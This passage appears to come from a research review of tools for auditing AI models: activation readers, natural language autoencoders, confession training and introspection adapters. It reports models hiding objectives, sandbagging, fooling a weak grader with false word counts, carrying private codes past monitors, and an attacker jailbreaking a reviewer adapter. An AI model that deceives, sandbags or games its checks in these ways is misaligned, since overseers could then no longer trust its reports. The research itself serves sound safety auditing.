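Researchers can get more relevant labels from the main model's own behaviour. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses conversations in which a model has made an assumption about the user, such as whether they are married. After each conversation, researchers ask the model several questions. They keep the conversation only if the answers consistently reveal the same assumption, which they then use as the label.

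Bauer and colleagues make training questions from the main model's chain of thought. A language model splits the chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The reader has to answer from the first part's activations, and the correct answer comes from the second part. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the reader's average score on a set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Using more layers, text written by the main model and a stronger injection of the activations raised it to 0.435.

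These labels cover only beliefs that the main model eventually reveals through its answers or written reasoning. If the model conceals a belief in every situation that researchers observe, they cannot label it. They have to hope that a reader trained on revealed beliefs will also report concealed ones, but the main model may represent the two kinds of belief differently.

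## Do descriptions become truthful when a second model must rebuild the activations from them?

Natural language autoencoders do not need labelled activations. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in English, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The description scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. Slava Chalnev had independently published a very similar one in March.

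The reconstructor has the same role as the partner in the 2022 contest proposals, and its task is to rebuild the main model's activations. The hope is that true descriptions will help it do this better than false ones, so that training for useful descriptions also produces true ones.

### What the training rewards

Let $h$ be an activation, $z$ the verbaliser's description of it, and $\hat h(z)$ the activation that the reconstructor produces from the description. Training minimises the average, over activations from a large collection of text, of the squared error

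$$\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2.$$

All the activations come from one layer, and the researchers rescale each to length one. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they are equally common. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.28, 0.96) for the second, both squared errors are 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. The fraction of variance explained is then 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score zero.

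The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the main model, with the reconstructor cut off after the layer that supplies the activations. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. An unmodified copy has not been trained on activations in that position, so it writes nonsense. In early runs that started from an unmodified copy, the text sometimes became garbled even as the fraction of variance explained rose.

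Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Opus never sees the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. After the warm start, the pair typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

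Each step of the main training then goes as follows:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each description. A smaller error earns the description a higher reward.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions that beat the others for the same activation.
4. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets.

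The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its weights affect the error only through the words it samples. A KL penalty keeps its writing close to the warm-started version's.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it also doesn't require the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They credit the warm start and the KL penalty with keeping the text readable. By the end of training, their pairs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

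### What the descriptions helped auditors find

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. This is good evidence for the method because the descriptions led to training examples that people could check.

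The audit also looked for cases where the model suspected a test without saying so. A grading model checked descriptions from 50 random points in each transcript for awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that at least one description expressed this awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced the suspicion there. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations with users.

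Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect it. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them the other way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an activation recording only that a prompt looks artificial, or is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to these changes the same way. The results therefore show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use, but don't establish whether that difference is a belief about being tested.

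The researchers could also edit a description and see whether the main model's behaviour changed to match. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two results, they replaced the main model's activation $h$ with

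$$h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At high enough strengths the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

Adding a "mouse" direction might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so the description had probably captured something that influenced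 the choice. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and the sampling settings.

The method's most demanding test was the auditing game, in which the main model hides its goal of exploiting flaws in reward models. An AI investigator that could see the descriptions, but not the training data used to instill the goal, discovered the goal in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the idea that reward models have them.

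This success may not come entirely from reading activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the test model, so its own weights contained the planted knowledge, and it could draw on them just as an activation oracle can draw on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that training the verbaliser drew out what the test model knew. That is still useful to an auditor, but it makes the game weaker evidence that the descriptions are faithful to particular activations.

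A verbaliser can also describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tried this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) on models trained to hide a Taboo word, and recovered the word for most of the models. They also found that a verbaliser trained for the original model usually works on lightly fine-tuned versions without retraining.

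A model can have hidden knowledge that nobody planted. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English, after removing documents that gave the answer away. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the document. Descriptions can therefore reveal information that a model doesn't give when asked. But the verbaliser is also a language model, so it may have learned to make some of these inferences itself.

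### Confabulated details

The descriptions also contain many plausible but false claims that fit the subject, which researchers call confabulations. For example, when Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser generated the false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. In the Anthropic study, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about entities, such as people and places, and 24% of claims about specific details.

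A claim is more likely to be true if it reappears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to fall, because training should favour true claims if they help the reconstructor more.

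*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written sentences both increased as reconstruction improved. The paper also tested the four versions Anthropic had released for open models. In the table, a judge that sees only the description answers questions about the text and picks the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge compares each claim in the description with the text.

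| Main model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can therefore be good enough to identify a text even if most of its details are wrong. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text ended with someone's real name, but it gave three invented names.

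Chalnev's version also combined accurate matching with false details. Given a description and 1,000 activations, his reconstructor picked the right activation 95.7% of the time. Yet for a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. It preserved the structure of the situation, which was apparently enough to distinguish that activation from the others.

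These figures concern claims about the text, which people can check. They don't measure how often a description is right about the main model's plans or suspicions, but they are a reason to doubt a description's claims about these when nothing else supports them.

### Starting from false descriptions

In July 2026, two researchers tested how much the truthfulness of the descriptions depends on the warm start. They used Anthropic's released code to train several verbalisers for Qwen2.5-7B, varying only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start.

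They first added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude instead wrote a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, mentions of the city fell to 9% of descriptions within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. Descriptions have a limited length, and these phrases took up space without helping the reconstructor.

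In the main experiment, Claude was told to identify the relevant features of each text and then write something related but false. One text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art. In its summary, Claude wrote that the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages and that the required materials included silk, glue and scissors.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 unseen texts into claims and score each one. They called a claim plausible if it was a true statement about the text, because they could not check it against the model's computation. The table also includes two smaller experiments with other warm starts.

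| Summaries in the warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| Only the paragraph about the last token | 0.67 | – | – |
| A copy of the last 64 tokens | 0.67 | – | – |

The verbaliser that started with false statements ended up almost as useful to its reconstructor as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training made it slightly more truthful. Training also removed almost two thirds of the normal verbaliser's plausible claims, while the reconstructions from its descriptions improved.

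The researchers offered two explanations. The first is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true elements. Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly, even when it was making everything else up. Earlier tests had shown that removing the final paragraph of a description, which deals with that token, ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other paragraphs hardly affects it. The verbaliser trained only on final paragraphs reached 0.67 in fewer steps, which supports this explanation.

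The other explanation is that the false claims carry information. Claude's inventions depended on the text it was reading, so a passage about exercise produced different falsehoods from one about cookery. If similar texts regularly produce similar falsehoods, the reconstructor can learn to infer the activations from the falsehoods, which then act as an unintended code. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments don't determine how much each contributes.

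The study used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration. Its normal verbaliser was also much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, so a more capable verbaliser might respond differently to a false start. But the Opus verbaliser explained less of the variance (0.61 against 0.70), so ranking the two by variance explained would put the less truthful one first. Lek and colleagues' results on other models make it unlikely that the fall in plausible claims is specific to this experiment, though they didn't repeat the false start.

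### Why a good reconstruction can't guarantee a true description

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can establish what a person will learn from the text. Let $\sigma$ be any rule that consistently replaces each text with a different one and is reversible. Suppose the verbaliser applies $\sigma$ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor reverses it before doing anything else. Then

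$$\big\|h - \hat h\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))\big)\big\|^2 = \|h - \hat h(z)\|^2$$

and every score stays the same. In the SmartVault, $\sigma$ could swap "safe" and "stolen". Every report about the diamond would then mislead its owner, and the reconstructor would do exactly as well as before.

The KL penalty makes such a swap unlikely, because the warm-started verbaliser would seldom have called a safe diamond stolen. However, the penalty also preserves any bad habits from the warm start, which in the false-start experiment had trained the verbaliser to write falsehoods. Any protection it gives therefore depends on whether the original summaries were true, and another model wrote those without seeing the activations.

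Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training, so the reconstructor did not rely much on exact phrasing. This is evidence against steganography in the choice of words. But a code made of false statements would survive these changes, as it would survive Cunningham's Synonymizer.

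Denamganaï replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbaliser. For Qwen2.5-7B, the new reconstructor worked as well with the descriptions as the original did. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on some tests, which suggests that it and the verbaliser had developed a private convention. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise reports that models pass the reconstruction test by conveying the gist or by using private codes.

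Private codes don't account for most of the problem. Denamganaï collected 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. A separate model wrote a true account of each one, then made rival accounts by changing one or two claims. A language model judge had to pick out the true account using either the description or the conversation itself. On the scoring scale, 0% is the result when the evidence comes from the wrong conversation, and 100% is a perfect ranking. The judge scored 92% to 100% with the conversation, but 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the description. Telling which conversation a description came from was much easier, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

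This difference follows from the training objective. The reconstructor is trained to approximate one activation, not to reject a false account that resembles the true one. If two situations produce nearly the same activation, confusing them reduces the reward very little. A description that gets the subject, the genre and the last word right may receive most of the available reward without getting any facts right.

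Someone monitoring a model can already read the conversation, so it matters more whether descriptions reveal something the conversation doesn't contain. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint and ran them again without it, to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little of the information. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found no improvement after the first 100 training steps. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. The probe's success suggests that, at least in Denamganaï's models, the activations contain some of this information and the verbaliser leaves it out.

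Training descriptions to be useful to a second model is therefore not enough to make them truthful. ARC's counterexamples described a reporter that could help its partner with false answers, and the false-start experiment produced one through ordinary training, although the researchers had to push it in that direction. Such training does seem to make descriptions informative, since they have to distinguish one activation from another, and they drop whatever doesn't help. The audits show that this information can help an investigator who treats it as a lead.

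### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the squared error. When several activations fit a description, the best single guess points along their average, $\mu$. For activations of length one, its expected error is

$$2 - 2\|\mu\|.$$

Suppose four equally likely activations point north, south, east and west. A description that means "east or west" rules out half of them, but east and west average to zero, just as all four do. The lowest achievable reconstruction error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

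Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it with the help of the description. If a noisy activation lies halfway between north and east, the description "east or west" is now enough for the reconstructor to choose east. The verbaliser's reward depends on how much its description helps across many levels of noise. Compared with standard training, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 83.7% to 71.9% on Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% on Gemma and from 81.3% to 72.8% on Apertus, a third open model. The descriptions remained about as useful on average. Most claims still failed the check, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't require descriptions to be true either.

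A more direct remedy is to reward true claims, as Bazzani and Mossing did. Their work is the nearest thing to a reply from Anthropic, since Mossing also co-wrote the original paper. They trained verbalisers for 500 steps in the usual way, then for 50 more with an additional reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text before the activation and with several possible continuations, then scored its accuracy from 1 to 9. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that descriptions less often mentioned concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

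Applying this kind of reward throughout training taught the verbaliser to avoid errors by being vague. For example, one text announced an event in Cornell's Korean language programme. The standard verbaliser placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only in a short final phase of training largely avoided this vagueness.

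Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction eventually stops helping auditors. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the verbaliser got better at revealing Taboo words but worse at identifying a book's period and describing how the model had solved a maths problem, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. The researchers suggest that the verbaliser may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help the reconstructor more. Developers who stop training at the best reconstruction score may therefore get a worse auditing tool than they had earlier.

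The accuracy reward covers only what the judge can check. The judge is told to ignore claims about the author's intentions or the model's inner state, so they don't affect this reward. Auditors most need a verbaliser for those claims, and their accuracy depends on whether honesty about the text carries over to them. ARC's baseline relied on the same uncertain generalisation.

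## Can an adapter or extra training make a model report on itself honestly?

Activation oracles and verbalisers are separate models that interpret the main model's activations. Developers can instead train the main model to answer questions about itself. It already uses its activations to answer, so no second network has to learn to read them.

Without such training, models describe themselves badly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. When the researchers described a situation in general terms and asked the models directly what they would do, the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Their answers about AI assistants in general predicted their own behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.16.

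Developers can train honest reporting into the model's weights or into an adapter. Changing the weights produces a single model that does its work and reports on it, but the training may also affect the work. An adapter can stay off until the work is done, so developers can train it to flag problems as readily as they like without making the model less useful. Both approaches need examples of honest reports, so someone has to know what the model should have reported.

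### Training the model's own weights

Training a model to admit wrong answers to factual questions can also lead it to admit a secret plan. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 factual questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model says honestly whether it was. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, a method they call self-report fine-tuning.

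The researchers tested it on four long tasks. In each, the model's instructions contained a secret objective and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to book travel for a conference and choose American Airlines for every flight, although it was far more expensive. In another, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address while planning a day trip. For comparison, the researchers also ran each task without a secret objective. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a secret objective.

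They scored the answers with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of confessions that were true and $R$ is the share of secret objectives that the model confessed to. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having an objective and scored 0. The trained model averaged 0.98. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. When the researchers gave the trained model an innocent cover story to use, it revealed less on only one of the four tasks.

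Training changed only the model's answers under questioning. It still pursued its secret objectives about as often as before and was just as good at avoiding suspicion. Li and colleagues also asked the trained model about work that the original GPT-4.1 had done. This setup leaves the model that does the work unchanged, as an adapter would. Detection became slightly worse, the model revealed fewer details, and the cover stories were more effective.

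The secret was written in the model's instructions, so this experiment tests whether the model will disclose what it knows more than whether it can access hidden knowledge. Li and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to objectives learned in training, which a model might pursue without being able to describe.

The researchers also found little conclusive evidence about why the training works. The examples train GPT-4.1 both to give wrong answers and to admit them. Training on the admissions alone has almost no effect on later questioning, since the model already admits such mistakes when asked. *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* reports that changing the training data removed an unwanted side effect but made the method less effective.

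Other attempts to train models to report their own lies have transferred less well. Anthropic researchers got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings, then trained them to report whether they had lied. The ranking score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Larger models without this training often did better.

Training can also make a test model look more honest by damaging the deceptive behaviour that researchers planted in it. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li studied models trained to follow a secret instruction, and they warn that fine-tuning such a model for an audit may erase the behaviour the audit is supposed to uncover. Researchers therefore need to check that the model still follows its secret instruction after the training.

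### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its answer. In a system message, OpenAI asks the model to list the instructions it should have followed, report whether it followed each one, and describe anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

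The model could still try to deceive the judge of its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually pay better. Suppose that a coding problem is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance. Training then favours cheating. When the model confesses, it can lie and again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, or it can show exactly how it cheated. Honesty earns more on average whenever

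$$P(\text{judge accepts a true admission}) > P(\text{judge accepts a false denial}).$$

An admission is usually easy to support with evidence, and the judge has to check only the fault that the model has pointed out.

OpenAI tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. This increasingly fooled the judge, which was bad at counting. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted almost every failure.

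A reader's comment under *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* argues that this will not last. If a model says "this is fine", checking that statement is as hard as checking the original answer. The weak judge could confirm a wrong word count once someone pointed it out. But if a vault has tampered with its cameras in a way no person understands, a judge may believe the denial and reject the true admission. A model that admits only what the judge could confirm would then earn the highest reward, much as the human simulator does in ARC's baseline.

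OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in half of them, for example, it would have failed to confess in 8.8% of the cases where it misbehaved.

Even before the training, the model confessed fairly well, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions. The training may therefore have made the confessions more thorough without making the model more honest. In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that a newer version of the training mainly made the model more definite. When it had misbehaved, it more often said it had broken an instruction and less often said it was unsure.

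On a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, the confessions seemed to get worse. The model had been told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model might confess honestly to everything on the form but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

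Giving a model a separate block of output for honest statements may not add anything to ordinary honesty training. Researchers at Anthropic set aside such a block and rewarded only honest statements in it. This worked no better than training the assistant to be more honest in general, and the block often repeated the assistant's lies.

### An adapter that reviews the model's answer

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, put the honest reporter in an adapter. A review works as follows:

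1. The main model answers the user with the adapter off.
2. The software replaces the marker that ends the answer with a special one, switches the adapter on and adds a sentence that introduces the review. The sentence can be in the model's own voice, as if its personality had changed, or can come from someone investigating it.
3. The model reviews its answer and finishes with "PASS" or "FAIL".
4. The software deletes the review before the conversation continues, so the main model never sees it.

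To make training examples, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes tasks with two versions of the instructions. For example, if the task is to give feedback on a user's essay, one version is neutral and the other tells the model to avoid upsetting the user. The main model answers both versions. Claude compares the answers, knowing which instructions led to which, and writes the review that the adapter should learn to give. It then discards examples where the misbehaviour is too obvious or where the main model was probably unaware of it. The full collection has 28,321 examples from six models and covers 11 topics, such as sycophancy and fabricated statistics.

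Dietz and colleagues designed this procedure to address the human simulator problem. If someone could write the correct review after seeing only the answer, the adapter could learn to imitate that person. Claude compares two answers, which gives it information that a reviewer who saw only one would lack. But Claude still has to infer the main model's reasons from text, and the adapter may learn to make the same inferences.

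The main test used the rebuilt auditing-game model, which exploits invented biases in reward models and denies doing so. Half of the reviewed answers exploited one of these biases. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer that the reviewer classified correctly. Some adapters were trained on answers from the original Llama 3.3 70B, and others on answers from the test model.

| Reviewer | Biased answers | Clean answers | Average |
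|---|---|---|---|
| Test model, no adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Original Llama, as an outside reader | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| Adapter, original Llama's answers | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Adapter, test model's answers | 96.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Masked adapter, original Llama's answers | 78.0 | 91.5 | 84.8 |
| Masked adapter, test model's answers | 96.6 | 78.0 | 87.3 |

Comparing the adapter with the outside reader is more informative than comparing it with the test model, which passes every answer. The outside reader, the original Llama, had no information about the invented biases but still found almost half of the biased answers from the text alone. It wasn't trained to review answers, so giving it the same training as the adapter would show how much of the adapter's advantage comes from the test model's knowledge and how much from practice at spotting odd answers.

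The adapter's false alarms would matter more outside the test, where misbehaviour is rarer. If 100 of 100,000 answers were biased, the best adapter would correctly flag about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 4,700 others, so only 2% of its flags would be right. The outside reader would find only 46 of the biased answers, but 2.6% of its flags would be right.

The masked adapters are closer to ARC's idea of a reporter that reads what the main model worked out. The mask limits the adapter's effect to the text after the special marker, so the review draws on the same activations that the main model had while answering. Without it, the model processes the whole conversation again with the adapter on, which changes those activations. The mask also saves computation, since the software can reuse stored results.

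Masking lowered the average by 8.7 to 11.2 percentage points, although Dietz and colleagues had thought that unaltered activations might make the reviews more accurate. They suggest that an unmasked adapter can learn to amplify signs of misbehaviour as it processes the answer, making them easier to use in the review. If so, the 96.0% result doesn't establish that the adapter reads the main model's internal state from when it answered. The adapter may be rereading the answer with the help of information about the biases in the test model's weights, which would still be useful for an audit.

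The researchers trained each version only once and reported its best result from two to four introductory sentences. For adapters trained on the test model's answers, the choice of sentence changed accuracy by up to 9 points. The gap between the two masked adapters could therefore be due to chance. The evidence that masking lowers accuracy is stronger, since the drop appeared with both sources of training answers.

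Another experiment tried to estimate how much the reviews depend on self-knowledge. The researchers mismatched instructions and answers, so that answers written under neutral instructions appeared with biased ones, and vice versa. When Gemma-3-12B was trained and tested on its own answers, this lowered its accuracy by 9.2 points. When it was trained and tested on answers by Qwen, whose reasons it couldn't know, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge, but the two tests used different answers, which may account for some of it.

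The adapter did transfer well between topics. The version trained on the test model's answers had no training examples about reward hacking or closely related subjects, yet it did as well as the other unmasked version. On Qwen3-14B, adapters correctly classified 90.6% of examples from unfamiliar topics, compared with 81.0% for a linear probe. However, adapters detected fabricated statistics poorly without specific training. This may be because a model can invent a figure without representing it as false, which leaves no hidden knowledge for the adapter to reveal.

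The adapter reads the whole conversation, so text in the conversation can manipulate the review. An automated attacker that targeted the review needed about four attempts to get harmful content past it. Adding a short remark about being jailbroken to the introductory sentence protected one Qwen model through 50 attempts, but the additions tested on Gemma did not help.

### One adapter for many fine-tuned models

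Dietz and colleagues trained their adapter on the model they were auditing. A developer who fine-tunes the same original model many times would prefer one adapter that works on every version. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such adapters in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. Their method, diff interpretation tuning, teaches a model to describe how fine-tuning has changed it.

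Researchers made 4,760 small sets of weight changes. Each one makes the model bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, but only when the user's message starts with a certain three-digit code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 of these to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. They trained another adapter, on models that had each learned 100 versions of a news story, to give the story's headline.

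The table shows scores for Qwen3-4B. A judge rated how closely each answer matched the truth, from 1 to 5.

| Adapter | Models with a hidden topic | Models trained on a news story |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter did well on the task it was trained for and was almost useless on the other. The hidden-topic adapter could find a topic without being given the code, and it still worked when the researchers replaced the code with an invisible character. But adapters trained to report the code itself failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that a network can recognise a code without containing it in an easily recoverable form, just as a computer can check a password without storing it.

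Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended this method to larger models and more varied behaviours. Their collection contains 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. One mentions tidal pools whatever the subject, another adds errors when asked to correct spelling, and others downplay fire risks or act as careful medical experts. If $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the set of weight changes that plants behaviour $i$, and $A$ is the adapter, training minimises the average of

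$$-\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a general question about the model's behaviour and $y$ is a true description of behaviour $i$. Training changes only $A$. Because the same adapter has to work with every model, it can't succeed by memorising one confession.

A second training stage is meant to discourage invented reports. The researchers apply the adapter to models it wasn't trained on, and a judge scores each report from 1 to 10. They form pairs in which one report scores at least 7 and the other at least 2 points less. They also pair true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. Training then raises the probability of the better report relative to the worse one. This increased the rate of correct reports, especially on AuditBench.

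AuditBench is a hard test for the adapter because the benchmark's models learned different behaviours by different methods and then learned to deny them. An AI investigator with the adapter found the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads activations. Sheshadri and colleagues earlier reported 58% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead is small if the two sets of runs are comparable. When asked directly, models with the adapter gave at least one correct description of their hidden behaviour in 50 of 56 cases.

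The adapter was less successful with the auditing-game model. Over 100 questions, the model revealed 16 of 52 planted biases with the adapter and two without it. With the adapter, it never mentioned the underlying goal of getting high scores from reward models. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter on models that each had one behaviour to report, so it may have learned to describe individual habits but not what connects them.

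The adapter also helped expose nine models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Another model summarised the adapter's reports as five guesses, and these included the planted behaviour 57.8% of the time. The adapter reported that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but it didn't mention the cipher.

Larger models benefited more from the adapter. On new behaviours from familiar categories, the rate of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. More varied training data also helped. Going from one category to seven raised the 14-billion-parameter model's rate on familiar categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, its rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving.

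### Would the model confess to anything?

A model trained to confess may learn that people expect a confession and invent one. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their introspection adapter to the original Llama, which has no planted behaviour, the model often described behaviours from the adapter's training collection. Their main measure can't detect this problem because, as they note, it counts only correct reports from models that do have a behaviour to report. The AuditBench score is also lenient, since only one of the investigator's ten guesses has to be right.

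The adapter's results on two sandbagging models from the UK's AI Security Institute show how hard such reports can be to use. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, the two models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, one such response should raise that estimate to only about 19%. The reports also got the details wrong. The models typically said they answered a certain kind of question wrongly unless the user gave a password, which is how sandbagging worked in the adapter's training data. The researchers had no harmless fine-tuned version of Llama for comparison.

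How readily an adapter reports harm also depends on how common harmful models were in its training. Adding harmless roles, such as the medical expert, reduced the average rate at which the adapter correctly reported AuditBench's misaligned behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that training on so many harmless models biased the adapter towards harmless answers. An adapter trained mostly on harmful models would probably falsely report harm in harmless ones more often.

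Cooney and colleagues found that the original Llama claims several AuditBench habits it doesn't have, so some false confessions may come from the original model. Most of the adapter experiments used Llama, so they need a comparison with the original model answering the same questions.

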